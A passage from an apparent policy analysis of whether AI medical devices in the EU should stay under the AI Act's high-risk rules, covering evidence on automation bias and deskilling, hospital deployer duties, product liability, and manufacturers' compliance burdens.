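Evidence of a gradual decline over time, which CPME and HOPE call "model performance degradation", is even more limited. The Epic evaluation tested a model at a new site but did not follow its accuracy there over several years. Researchers have, however, measured the effect of updates. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026), a Norwegian team ran two versions of a CE-marked mammography model on past examinations. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared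 with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the results were almost identical, at 44.5% and 45.0%.

This update was an uneven improvement. The newer version agreed more often with radiologists about the cancers they had already found, but did not give its highest score to more of the cancers found later. MASAI, the best trial in the field, used the older version, 1.7, so its results no longer describe the latest software exactly. Requiring a new trial for every update would leave hospitals with older versions, but without any checks a worse version would go unnoticed.

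### Do clinicians follow wrong advice?

Researchers call the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence "automation bias". It is the best-supported of the risks that human oversight is meant to control. Sánchez describes three experiments, each of which tested a different way of being misled:

- **A wrong assessment.** Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. All of the first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.
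- **A missed cancer.** Ten breast-screening readers from England's National Health Service (NHS) read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. They caught a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when they worked alone, but only 39% when they had its help.
- **Wrong advice to trained doctors.** In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI solved six written cases with optional help from a language model. Those who received deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice.

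The results matter for the nodule program because a radiologist is supposed to catch its mistakes. If the program fails to mark a nodule, the radiologist may look at that part of the scan less carefully than they would without the program. Experience reduces the effect but does not remove it.

The size of the effect in ordinary practice is unknown. Researchers put far more errors into these tests than certified software would normally make, the readings had no consequences for patients, and the first experiment used no real AI. The third had no untrained group, so it shows only that this course did not fully protect these doctors, not that training is useless. In the MASAI trial, where radiologists worked with real software and real patients, screening with the software caught more cancers overall than screening without it. Automation bias may still have led the radiologists to miss some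 cancers, but fewer than the software helped them find.

In another experiment, doctors did about equally badly whether they believed the same wrong advice came from AI or from a human expert.

### Do clinicians lose their skills?

A related concern is that doctors who get used to AI become worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues studied this at four Polish endoscopy centres and published their results in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The team concluded that continuous exposure to AI might reduce detection, "suggesting a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour", as quoted by the medical news service HMP Global Learning Network.

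Sánchez called this the only direct evidence on the question, but overlooked a Norwegian trial published four months earlier. In that trial, Pedersen and colleagues had each doctor work without AI, then with it, then without it again, and found no significant loss of skill.

| | Poland (2025) | Norway (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Looked back at records before and after AI arrived | Followed the same doctors through three planned phases |
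| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 6 were experienced |
| Colonoscopies | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, with and without AI |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection without AI, before and after exposure | 28.4% and 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% and 27.2%; inexperienced: 31.9% and 36.3% |
| Odds ratio, after compared with before (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12); inexperienced: 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

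An odds ratio below 1 means that doctors detected less after exposure to AI. The apparent rise among inexperienced Norwegian doctors disappears in the odds ratio because it adjusts for differences between individual doctors, three of whom performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian interval is wide enough to include a moderate decline, and it overlaps with the Polish one. The Polish result may also have causes other than AI, such as a change in the mix of patients between the two periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, saw "several reasons to be cautious" about blaming AI alone. Neither study used random assignment. Loss of skill is therefore possible but not established, and hospitals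 should monitor for it.

### Recalls, incidents and the BMJ figure

Reported incidents add little evidence so far. According to an opinion article from September 2026 cited by Sánchez, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor in a patient's care. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received referrals about doctors alleged to have misused AI. These are allegations, and the article gives no details showing whether a certified device was at fault.

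A low number of reported incidents would not prove that devices are safe. If the nodule program and the radiologist both miss a tumour, the hospital may record a human error and never report the software. The sepsis model's failures went unnoticed for a similar reason.

CPME wrote in its March amendments to the device reform that high-risk devices approved through flexible routes in the EU were 2.9 times as likely to have safety alerts and recalls as similar devices in the United States. The figure comes from a cohort study in the BMJ, a British medical journal.

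The number can't support the case for the AI Act. The BMJ published the study in 2016, a year before the EU adopted the MDR, so the devices in it had reached the market under the older, looser directives. The study also covers medical devices in general, not AI. CPME cited it in a different debate, to oppose a change that would make it easier for manufacturers to rely on clinical data from another company's device. It is relevant there because CPME argues that the MDR was a response to this kind of reliance. As evidence about AI, the study shows at most that weak checks before sale can lead to more problems afterwards.

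### Does certification increase trust and use?

CPME and HOPE argued that uptake will remain slow if products are not "duly certified", but uptake may not be as slow as this suggests. In a study published in March 2026, 94% of healthcare providers said they already used AI or planned to, according to the European Science-Media Hub, a service of the European Parliament. That figure includes providers who only planned to use AI, so actual use could be much lower.

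Healthcare in Europe's *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 2,757 clinicians in 118 countries, in which 49% said they used AI in their work. Among those who used AI, 56% often used general-purpose tools. Frequent use of specialised clinical tools was less common, at 34%, but had risen from 22% a year earlier.

Clinicians use general-purpose chatbots more often than the specialised tools, even though the chatbots are normally not medical devices and carry no certificate for medical use. This complicates the argument about certification, because the lack of a certificate has not stopped clinicians from using AI. But many of those uses, such as searching the literature or drafting notes, carry less risk than diagnosis, so clinicians may still want certification when a patient's treatment depends on the answer.

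Radiology provides a more direct test, because all 173 products in the review by Antonissen and colleagues had a CE mark. The team still described adoption as limited. They considered uncertainty about clinical value the most critical barrier, and others included data privacy, poor integration with existing systems and unclear financial returns. Certification under the device laws has therefore not been enough to persuade hospitals to adopt these products widely.

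Certification under the AI Act might work better if it gave clinicians what they say they want. Survey respondents said they would trust AI more if they knew how it reached its recommendations, had strong evidence of safety and effectiveness, and could rely on clear governance and oversight. The Act's requirements on transparency and human oversight meet some of these conditions. They do less to provide evidence of clinical benefit, which the MDR already requires but does not make public. The survey questions were also about features rather than certificates, and people's answers about what would increase their trust may not match their behaviour.

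To test the claim by CPME and HOPE, researchers would have to compare the use of similar products with and without certification, or of the same product before and after it was certified. Neither the survey nor the radiology review did this. More trust is also not always good for patients, since the radiologists who accepted wrong mammogram ratings trusted the supposed AI too much.

### Would the AI Act have prevented these harms?

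No study has tested whether the AI Act's requirements would have prevented any of the harms described above. None could have done so for medical devices, because the high-risk duties do not apply to them until August 2028. Researchers can only ask how the requirements might have worked in the known cases.

The program that used cost as a measure of illness is the best example in favor of the Act. A provider required to examine its data and design choices for bias might have questioned why the program predicted spending. But the program allocated extra care and did not diagnose anyone, so it might not have counted as a medical device in the EU. The sepsis model is weaker evidence for the Act in particular, because a demanding clinical evaluation under the MDR could also have exposed its poor accuracy.

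To limit automation bias, Article 14 relies partly on users staying aware that they may trust a machine too much. The evidence gives reason to doubt that this is enough. The doctors who had taken the 20-hour course presumably knew of the risk, and wrong advice still misled them. Explanations may not solve the problem either. Sánchez warns that those generated after a prediction can make users more confident without helping them to spot errors. Having radiologists record their own reading before they see the program's marks might be a stronger safeguard, but none of these experiments tested that.

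Loss of skill is harder to address through product design. A hospital would have to check regularly how well its doctors perform without AI. Sánchez proposes these checks as a safety measure that still needs testing.

Better evidence could come after August 2028, when manufacturers will be selling older models that are exempt from the high-risk requirements alongside new ones that must meet them. Researchers could then compare errors and patient outcomes between the two groups. They would have to separate the effect of the law from technical progress, because newer software is often more accurate anyway, as with the two versions of the Norwegian mammography model.

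## What is at stake for the hospitals and doctors who use these devices?

Hospitals and doctors remain responsible for a patient's treatment even when software contributes to a mistake. Under the AI Act, they have to supervise high-risk devices, and manufacturers have to give them the means to do so. A move to Section B would end both duties, while national malpractice law would still apply to the hospital. This helps explain why CPME and HOPE defend a law that also creates work for their members. They wrote that human oversight, transparency and interpretability are "most important for the AI deployer".

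### What hospitals must do, and what manufacturers owe them

The deployer's duties under Article 26 of the AI Act apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028 and to the sensitive uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The table pairs the main duties listed in the European Commission's *Article 26* with what the manufacturer must supply under other articles.

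| The hospital must | The manufacturer must supply | Does the MDR put a similar duty on hospitals? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions for use | Instructions that state the device's purpose, accuracy, limits and known risks | No |
| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Oversight measures, either built in or described for the hospital to set up | No |
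| Make sure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative | Specifications for the input data, where appropriate | No |
| Monitor the device, and suspend its use if it may present a risk | A system for collecting and analysing data on performance | No, only the manufacturer must monitor |
| Report serious incidents immediately, first to the manufacturer and then to the distributor and the authorities | An investigation and corrective action | No, member states only have to encourage reporting |
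| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Automatic logs and, where relevant, an explanation of how to collect and interpret them | No |

A hospital that used the lung nodule program would have to name radiologists who could overrule it, and check that its scans suited the software. If the program began to miss nodules after the hospital changed its scanner settings, the hospital would have to tell the manufacturer and might have to stop using the program. The Act lets hospitals decide how to organise oversight. It requires "necessary support" for the radiologists who oversee the program but sets no minimum time per scan, so an understaffed hospital could appoint a radiologist who is too busy to check the results properly.

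The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides to what extent its authorities may fine public bodies.

The exemption for older models also covers hospitals, because it applies to "operators", a term that includes deployers. A radiology department could therefore have Article 26 duties for a program launched in 2029 but not for an unchanged program from 2027 on the same workstation. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030.

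### What would end under Section B

The device laws would not replace any of the duties in Article 26, but national laws would cover some of them. German rules, for example, already require hospitals to use medical devices for their intended purpose, to let only suitably trained people operate them and to report suspected serious incidents. The loss would therefore vary between countries. General rules like these are less likely to cover an AI system's input data or logs.

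For medical devices, the AI Act limits the manufacturer's reporting duty to breaches of fundamental rights, because the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) already requires manufacturers to report injuries. Article 26 of the AI Act has no such limit for hospitals, so it would create an EU-wide duty for them to report injuries from high-risk AI devices.

Data protection law requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment before it processes health data in ways that pose a high risk to people. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers, such as hospitals, to use the manufacturer's instructions under Article 13 for this assessment. Under Section B, a hospital would still have to assess the nodule program, but the AI Act would no longer guarantee it that information.

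Hospitals would also lose a new permission to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The AI omnibus, as published in the Official Journal, gives this permission to deployers of high-risk systems in exceptional cases. If other data were not enough, a hospital could use it to check whether the nodule program misses more tumours in one ethnic group, though it would not have to. Article 2(2) does not list the permission among the rules that still apply under Section B.

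Some hospitals could demand by contract what the Act requires. A large hospital group can refuse to buy software without logs or performance data, but a small practice usually has to accept what the seller offers. The Act therefore helps buyers with little bargaining power most, though they may also find its duties hardest to meet.

### The weaker duty to train staff

Article 4 of the AI Act concerns AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. Providers and deployers originally had to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of it. Since July 2026, they have had to "take measures to support the development" of it, but the amended article does not require them to guarantee any particular level. Lawmakers said the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies.

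A hospital must still consider its staff's knowledge and experience, and the patients they will use the system on. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the AI Board must adopt recommendations. A short course for radiologists on the weaknesses of the nodule program would probably satisfy Article 4, even if some of them learned little from it.

Article 26 sets a stricter duty to assign competent, trained people to oversight, and the omnibus did not change it. Section A therefore matters more for training than it did before the amendment.

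Article 4, on AI literacy, covers AI of every risk level, but Article 2(2) does not list it among the articles that apply to Section B products. If medical devices moved to Section B, the Act, read literally, would require a hospital to support AI literacy among staff who use a chatbot to draft letters, but not among those who use a high-risk device to look for cancer.

### Does the fundamental rights assessment reach medical devices?

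Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* describes this as a duty for bodies governed by public law. The duty also applies to private organisations that provide public services, so it can cover private hospitals.

The article covers only systems that are high-risk under Annex III, so a hospital does not need this assessment for the nodule program. It would need one for software that triages emergency patients, even if that software were also a certified medical device. The omnibus's rule for such overlaps concerns only the manufacturer's conformity assessment, so it does not change the hospital's duty.

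For the triage software, the hospital would describe how and how often it planned to use the system, which patients the system could affect and how it could harm them. The hospital would also explain who would supervise the system and how patients could complain, and send the results to the authority. It may now refer to its data protection assessment where the two assessments overlap, and the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, must provide a template that allows this.

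Patients' right to be told about AI depends on the same division. Article 26 requires hospitals to tell people when an Annex III system helps make decisions about them, so it covers the triage patient but not the patient whose scan the nodule program analyses.

### What logs and documents prove in a dispute

Suppose a patient learns that a scan taken 18 months earlier already showed a tumour, and sues. The patient's lawyers would look more closely at the manufacturer if the program's log recorded that it had not marked the tumour, and at the radiologist if the log recorded a mark that the radiologist dismissed. Logs can therefore count against doctors as well as protect them, and careful doctors gain more from them than careless ones.

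The instructions for use matter for a similar reason. A hospital that used the program for a patient with scarred lungs would be in a weak position if the manufacturer had warned that it was unreliable for such patients, but would have a good defence if the manufacturer knew of the problem and left it out of the instructions. Under Section B, the hospital would lose less here than with logs, because the MDR has its own rules on instructions.

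The hospital in this example could already have deleted the log. Article 26 requires it to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Because a disease can take years to be discovered, hospitals that want to use logs as evidence will have to keep them for longer than six months, within the limits of data protection law.

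Article 26 can also increase hospitals' liability risk, because a patient could cite a missing training record or an ignored warning as evidence of negligence. Under Section B, hospitals would have fewer EU duties to breach. CPME and HOPE mentioned that logs are useful in liability disputes, but did not mention this added risk.

### Software under the new Product Liability Directive

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the manufacturer sells it on its own or inside a machine. The 1985 directive it replaces left this unclear for stand-alone software.

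To claim compensation from the manufacturer, an injured patient must show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court may consider a system's ability to keep learning after sale when deciding whether it was defective. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by its own updates or by the lack of an update needed for safety.

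The directive makes defects in complex products easier to prove. If a patient presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its technical file. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption.

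The choice between Section A and Section B matters for this second presumption. The directive's recitals give the example of a product that lacks the logging functions required by EU or national law. Under Section A, a new nodule program without automatic logs would breach Article 12 of the AI Act from August 2028, which could help the patient establish a defect. Under Section B, its maker would have no such duty until the Commission or lawmakers created one. The patient could still sue and ask for documents, but the court could not order the maker to disclose logs if the program had never kept any.

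Doctors and hospitals benefit indirectly, because a patient with a strong claim against the manufacturer has less reason to pursue them. But the directive gives claims to injured people, so a hospital that has compensated a patient can use it only if the hospital has taken over the patient's claim. Otherwise the hospital depends on its contract with the manufacturer and on national law, and a log could be its best evidence.

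The directive does not cover a doctor's own negligence either. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims involving AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. A radiologist in Spain and one in Poland could therefore face different rules for the same mistake with the same program.

### AI that a hospital builds for itself

The dispute over Section A and Section B is mostly about products that companies sell. Some hospitals also develop their own software, and Article 5(5) of the MDR exempts it from most of that regulation. The device must still meet the general safety and performance requirements in Annex I, and the hospital must:

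- keep the device within its own legal entity and not produce it on an industrial scale
- justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs at an appropriate level of performance
- use a suitable quality management system
- document the device and publish a declaration about it
- review its clinical experience and correct any problems

If a university hospital built its own version of the nodule program, no notified body would take part, so the program would not meet the second condition in Article 6(1) of the AI Act. It would not be high-risk, and Articles 8 to 15 and Article 26 would not apply to it under either section. The AI Act could therefore give a patient more protection when the hospital buys a program than when it builds one with the same function.

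This gap suits hospitals, which may be one reason CPME and HOPE did not mention it. There are sensible arguments for it. Hospital-built software can serve patients with rare diseases whom companies ignore, and its developers work close to its users. But the developers can overlook bias in their own data, and nobody outside the hospital has to check the software before its first use.

The exemption does not help with emergency triage. The definitions in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* include supply "for own use" in "putting into service", so a hospital that built its own triage system would be both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system, with the duties of both. Under the new liability directive, anyone who develops a product for their own use is also a manufacturer, though a public hospital might argue that the rule does not apply to it because it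 does not act commercially.

### Chatbots that nobody has certified for medicine

José Antonio Trujillo, a Spanish doctor who specialises in AI, calls doctors' use of general-purpose chatbots "shadow AI". In *Shadow IA en Salud* (2026), he points out that doctors can use these tools in their practice on their own phones, even if the hospital has not bought them or connected them to patient records. He argues that the AI Act cannot close this gap.

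Some American experts think general-purpose language models used in clinical practice should already count as medical devices. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) summarises a viewpoint article in JAMA Internal Medicine that reached this conclusion and proposed licensing AI as authorities license clinicians. In the EU, whether a tool counts as a device depends on the purpose its developer states, not on how doctors use it.

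The doctor is then worse off than the user of a certified device, because the developer has not validated the tool for that clinical use and the hospital may have no record of the question or the answer. Keeping devices in Section A does not change this.

Article 4 still applies, but only to staff and others who use AI on the hospital's behalf. A hospital that had banned chatbots could argue that a doctor who secretly used one was not acting on its behalf. The doctor might then be the deployer, since the Act's exception for personal use does not cover professional work.

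A hospital that adapts a chatbot for its own purposes takes on more responsibility. If it configured a general chatbot to triage emergency patients, for example, it could become the provider of a high-risk system. Under the omnibus, the original developer must then share technical documentation and known limitations, and provide access for testing. The developer doesn't have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, so a hospital should check the terms before it starts.

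The developer's terms give it less protection against a claim by an injured patient. A chatbot is a product under the new liability directive, and a manufacturer cannot exclude its liability to patients by contract. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product. A developer that knows many doctors consult its chatbot would struggle to argue that this use was unforeseeable, but no court has yet applied the directive to such a case.

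### What American hospitals and doctors asked for

In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on medical devices with generative AI. The FDA (2026) invited comments until 19 October and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that healthcare providers asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The providers argued that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own products.

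American hospital and doctor groups have raised concerns similar to those of CPME and HOPE. In December 2025 the American Hospital Association (AHA) told the FDA that existing frameworks for medical devices did not yet fully account for bias, invented answers and declining performance. The Federation of American Hospitals (FAH, 2026) accepted that providers are responsible for the care they give, but wanted developers to be accountable for harm that their AI causes. The American Medical Association (AMA) went further and asked for limits on doctors' liability for AI errors, because it said this liability made doctors hesitate to use the technology.

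In an FDA consultation before the March letter, American hospitals and medical groups said manufacturers should monitor AI devices after sale, according to MedTech Dive. Many said they lacked the resources to do it themselves. CPME and HOPE did not ask in the letter for hospitals' role to be limited in this way. Article 26 of the AI Act, which they defend, requires European hospitals to share the monitoring but provides no money for it.

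## What would two sets of rules cost manufacturers and patients?

Most of the extra work the AI Act would give device manufacturers comes from new checks rather than repeated ones. Their complaints about mismatched definitions, scarce assessors and missing standards are better founded than their complaint about parallel assessments. But a move to Section B would not add assessors or complete the missing standards. The delay figures manufacturers cite also reflect the device laws, which would apply either way.

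### What the manufacturers ask for

During the talks on the AI omnibus, MedTech Europe, COCIR and DigitalEurope argued to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the member states' ambassadors that the MDR and IVDR already set rigorous requirements. Adding AI Act obligations, they said, "does not raise the bar" but makes compliance more complex and could slow patients' access to new technology, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026). RAPS reported that Erik Vollebregt, a lawyer who has worked on the device reform as an external expert, said the Commission knew that integrating the AI Act was among the device industry's biggest problems.

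These associations do not ask lawmakers to abolish the AI requirements. MedTech Europe's position paper *MDR/IVDR Revision* (5 May 2026) welcomes the move to Section B but insists that it "does not amount to deregulation". The paper proposes adding a paragraph 8a to Article 5 of the MDR and the IVDR. This would require the Commission to adopt a delegated act within 12 months of the reform's entry into force, writing the relevant requirements of Chapter III, Section 2, of the AI Act into Annex I of each device law.

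This is much firmer than the Commission's text, which sets no deadline. If the reform entered into force by early August 2027 and the Commission met the 12-month deadline, it would adopt the new requirements before the AI Act's duties for devices were due to begin. MedTech Europe had already said in April that it shared its critics' concern that relying on future acts could create a period of legal uncertainty.

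The amendment still leaves two gaps. It does not make the move to Section B wait for the Commission to act, so devices would be left without the requirements if the Commission acted late. It also covers only Section 2, which leaves out the hospital's duties as a deployer. A month earlier, MedTech Europe had wanted to include those duties.

BVMed, the German medical technology association, wants fewer additions. Its *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (2026), published in March, asks lawmakers to add only the AI requirements "not already covered by the MDR". How much that would add depends on who decides what the MDR covers. BVMed's *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der EU-Kommission zu Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen* (2025), a letter to Germany's economy ministry on behalf of several industry groups, states that the AI Act's concept of human oversight largely follows from requirements already in the MDR.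 On that view, the Commission would have little to add from Article 14, the Act's human oversight provision. Two associations can therefore both promise to keep the safeguards but have quite different requirements in mind.

In a joint statement of October 2026, ESTRO and five industry associations argued for a single assessment on clinical as well as administrative grounds. They said it would let the notified body judge safety, clinical performance and the risks of AI together, in the setting where clinicians use the device, while keeping transparency, data governance and human oversight. Spain's pharmacists' council, the Consejo General de Colegios Farmacéuticos, summarised the statement in *La industria sanitaria europea reclama una regulación única para la inteligencia artificial*.

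MedTech Europe also points to aviation, a Section B sector, where the EU Aviation Safety Agency builds AI requirements into its existing safety rules. The association calls this approach a proven success but gives no supporting results. The comparison is also imperfect because aviation has a central EU agency with its own technical staff, while dozens of separate notified bodies assess medical devices and would have to interpret the new requirements in the same way.

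### Would manufacturers do the same work twice?

The case for a single law is clearest for continuous glucose monitors, one of MedTech Europe's examples. An algorithm turns the sensor's signal into a blood sugar reading, which a diabetic patient may use to decide how much insulin to take. A wrong reading is dangerous whether the sensor or the algorithm caused it, and the MDR already requires the manufacturer to analyse that danger. If the manufacturer also had to analyse the algorithm separately for the AI Act, it could end up with two risk files for one hazard and would have to keep them consistent through every update.

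Small companies would find two sets of rules hardest to handle, because interpreting a law takes them as much work as it takes a large company. MedTech Europe counts more than 37,000 medical technology companies in the EU, 90% of them small or medium-sized.

CPME, HOPE and their allies replied in the coalition letter of July 2026 that lawmakers had "already solved" this problem in the AI Act. They listed a single set of technical documentation, integrated quality management and monitoring, one declaration of conformity, and incident reports linked to the existing system for devices. The table adds the articles behind these claims and the work that would remain.

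| Task | What the AI Act provides | What the manufacturer would still have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | It can be part of the existing process (Article 9(10)) | Risks to fundamental rights, and risks specific to AI that the existing analysis missed |
| Technical documentation | One set for both laws (Article 11(2)) | Details of the training data, the model and human oversight |
| Quality management | The AI procedures can join the existing system (Article 17(3)) | Procedures for managing data |
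| Assessment before sale | One procedure, under the MDR or IVDR (Article 43(3)) | Evidence for each high-risk requirement |
| Declaration of conformity | One for both laws (Article 47(3)) | A reference to the AI Act |
| Monitoring after sale | It can be part of the existing plan (Article 72(4)) | Where relevant, how the device interacts with other AI systems |
| Serious incidents | Injuries go through the existing system (Article 73(10)) | Separate reports of breaches of fundamental rights |

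For devices that already need a notified body, the AI Act does not create the "separate conformity pathway for the AI component" that MedTech Europe warned about. Article 43(3) provides for a shared notified body, which BVMed described in July 2025 as the way to avoid a second assessment. The March letter mistakenly cited Article 8(2) for this provision.

The right-hand column lists mostly new work. If the maker of the lung nodule program has never checked its training scans for bias or built automatic logs, doing so duplicates nothing. Some work would still be repeated. If the maker has already tested, under the MDR, whether radiologists rely too heavily on the program's marks, it could reuse that test for Article 14. But it would have to explain how the results meet each part of a differently worded article, and the notified body would charge for reading the explanation.

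It is unclear how much all this would cost. MedTech Europe and BVMed both argue for integrating the AI requirements into the device laws, but neither gives a cost estimate in making that case. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated in the explanatory memorandum that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. These figures cover all sectors and predate the final text, so they are a poor guide to compliance costs for a class IIb device.

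Manufacturers sometimes cite a much larger figure, around €500 billion a year, from the cross-industry statement on the omnibus that MedTech Europe signed in March 2026. This is the statement's figure for the cost of complying with regulation in general, so it doesn't show what the AI Act would cost for a medical device.

### Definitions that do not match

BVMed's 2025 letter is the most useful industry document on conflicts between the two laws because it names the provisions. One conflict, over when an update needs a new assessment, could cause real duplication. BVMed asked the Commission to issue guidance specific to medical devices and to recognise in it that manufacturers already control periodic retraining and local adjustments through their MDR procedures.

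The definition of an AI system causes trouble earlier, when a company is deciding whether the Act applies. Many devices use statistical methods or decision rules that engineers would not normally call AI. BVMed considers the exceptions in the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 too narrow to settle such cases. A manufacturer that decided its product was not AI could face a recall or a ban on sales if an authority later disagreed.

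A move to Section B would not remove this uncertainty. MedTech Europe's own amendment would apply the new requirements to devices that are high-risk AI systems under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, so manufacturers would still have to work out whether their products met that definition.

Clinical investigations are a more serious problem. The MDR lets a manufacturer test an uncertified device on patients under controlled conditions, and many companies need such a study to get a certificate. BVMed feared that the AI Act would treat the study as putting the system into service. The manufacturer would then need to show compliance with the Act before it could collect the evidence the MDR requires for certification.

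Three months later, BVMed's *Simplification* (2025) described the problem differently, noting that the AI Act excludes testing and development before sale but has no category for investigational devices. The exclusion does not solve the problem, because it does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Both papers predate the AI omnibus, which changed the Act's rules on such tests. BVMed asked for a plain statement that the MDR governs clinical investigations of AI devices. This would remove any remaining doubt without taking devices out of Section A.

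Other requests in the letter would reduce the number of products under the high-risk rules, which is a different aim from removing overlap. BVMed wanted AI to count as a safety component only if it performs a direct safety function, such as an emergency stop in a surgical robot. It also wanted regulators to consider whether a doctor's supervision would prevent the harm. The omnibus has since narrowed the definition, but not as far as BVMed wanted. The experiments on automation bias are a reason for caution about relying on supervision, since even very experienced radiologists often accepted wrong suggestions they were supposed to catch.

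BVMed has a better argument about low-risk software. Because Rule 11 of the MDR puts little software in class I, most medical AI software becomes high-risk under the AI Act. The Act lets providers of some Annex III systems avoid high-risk status if they can show that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. BVMed wants lawmakers to extend this exception to devices that are high-risk through Article 6(1). This would remove checks as well as paperwork, but for the products where checks are least useful.

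BVMed warned in the letter that some class I devices might need a notified body under the AI Act merely because technical standards were not ready. But the rule it cites, Article 43(1), applies to biometric systems, such as software that recognises emotions, and not to emergency triage software or most other devices.

The July coalition wants to resolve such conflicts through guidance, and cites the joint guidance of June 2025 as evidence that coordination works. BVMed found that guidance disappointing and wrote that it mostly repeats the wording of the two laws without interpreting it. MDCG describes the document as a "first set of answers" that it will keep updating. The coalition's solution is reasonable, but manufacturers have good grounds for saying that they have not yet received guidance that resolves the conflicts.

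### Are there enough qualified notified bodies?

In October 2025, BVMed counted 51 notified bodies designated under the MDR, almost all of them authorised to assess medical software. It argued that they had proven expertise and should not need a full new designation for AI. But authorisation for software is weak evidence of competence in AI. An assessor who can review an infusion pump's code may never have judged whether a set of training scans represents the patients a model will be used on.

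The AI Act addresses this difficulty but doesn't fully solve it. It lets existing notified bodies check the high-risk requirements only if authorities have already assessed their independence and competence. BSI (2026), whose group includes one of the larger notified bodies, sees no great problem with independence, because the device laws set similar conditions. Competence is a harder problem, because authorities designated these bodies to assess medical devices before the AI Act existed and had no reason to test whether their staff understood risks specific to AI.

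It is unknown how many bodies could pass such a test. In March 2026, BVMed reported that member states had not finished designating the responsible authorities and that notified bodies authorised under the AI Act were not yet available. *Notified bodies highlight issue that could ‘massively hinder’ AI regulation* (Taylor, 2025) reports a warning from Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, that a shortage of organisations to review AI devices could "massively hinder" the regulation. DNV, a certification company, told Medical Device Network that AI duties were being added to the MDR process when demand for notified bodies was already high, though it expected the change to eventually help innovation and consistency.

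Lawmakers have responded to part of this. According to the July coalition, the AI omnibus lets a notified body have its AI competence recognised in several product areas through a single application and assessment. That is close to the pragmatic designation BVMed had asked for. It saves notified bodies paperwork, but they still have to find and train specialists whom technology companies also want to hire.

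The shortage would remain if the Commission wrote the high-risk requirements into Annex I of the MDR, because the same 51 or so organisations would need the same experts to check them. The Commission's reform keeps the AI Act's criteria for notified bodies, and MedTech Europe itself supports AI-specific designation criteria and investment in the bodies' capacity. Moving devices to Section B would ease the pressure only while there were no AI-specific requirements to check.

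### Standards that are not ready

A harmonised standard is a technical document that describes one accepted way of meeting a legal requirement. For the AI Act, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write these documents at the Commission's request. If a manufacturer follows a standard, its product is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without a standard, the manufacturer has to make its own case to the notified body that, for instance, its data are "sufficiently representative".

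The Commission originally wanted the AI standards by the end of April 2025. In March 2026, the industry association BVMed said they were still under development and that manufacturers therefore could not plan their certification with legal certainty. Team-NB, which represents the bodies that assess devices, disagrees with BVMed about much else, but it also expected the lack of standards to cause compliance problems.

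Late standards can cost AI makers more than late paperwork, because a company has to choose its training data and decide what the software will record long before it applies for a certificate. If a standard later required data on patients' ethnicity that the maker of the nodule program had not collected, the company might have to find new scans, retrain the model and repeat its clinical tests.

Lawmakers gave manufacturers some relief by postponing the duties for devices by a year, to August 2028. BVMed had asked for at least two years, based on experience with the MDR, whose deadlines the EU has extended several times because the system was not ready.

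Postponement addresses this complaint more directly than a change of section. A standard creates a presumption of conformity only for the law under which the Commission has recognised it. Standards written for Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act would not automatically count for new requirements in Annex I of the MDR, even if the wording were similar. The Commission would have to recognise them again under the device laws, and CEN and CENELEC might have to revise them first. Manufacturers could gain a more coherent set of standards, but they would probably have to wait longer for it.

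### Would devices arrive late or disappear?

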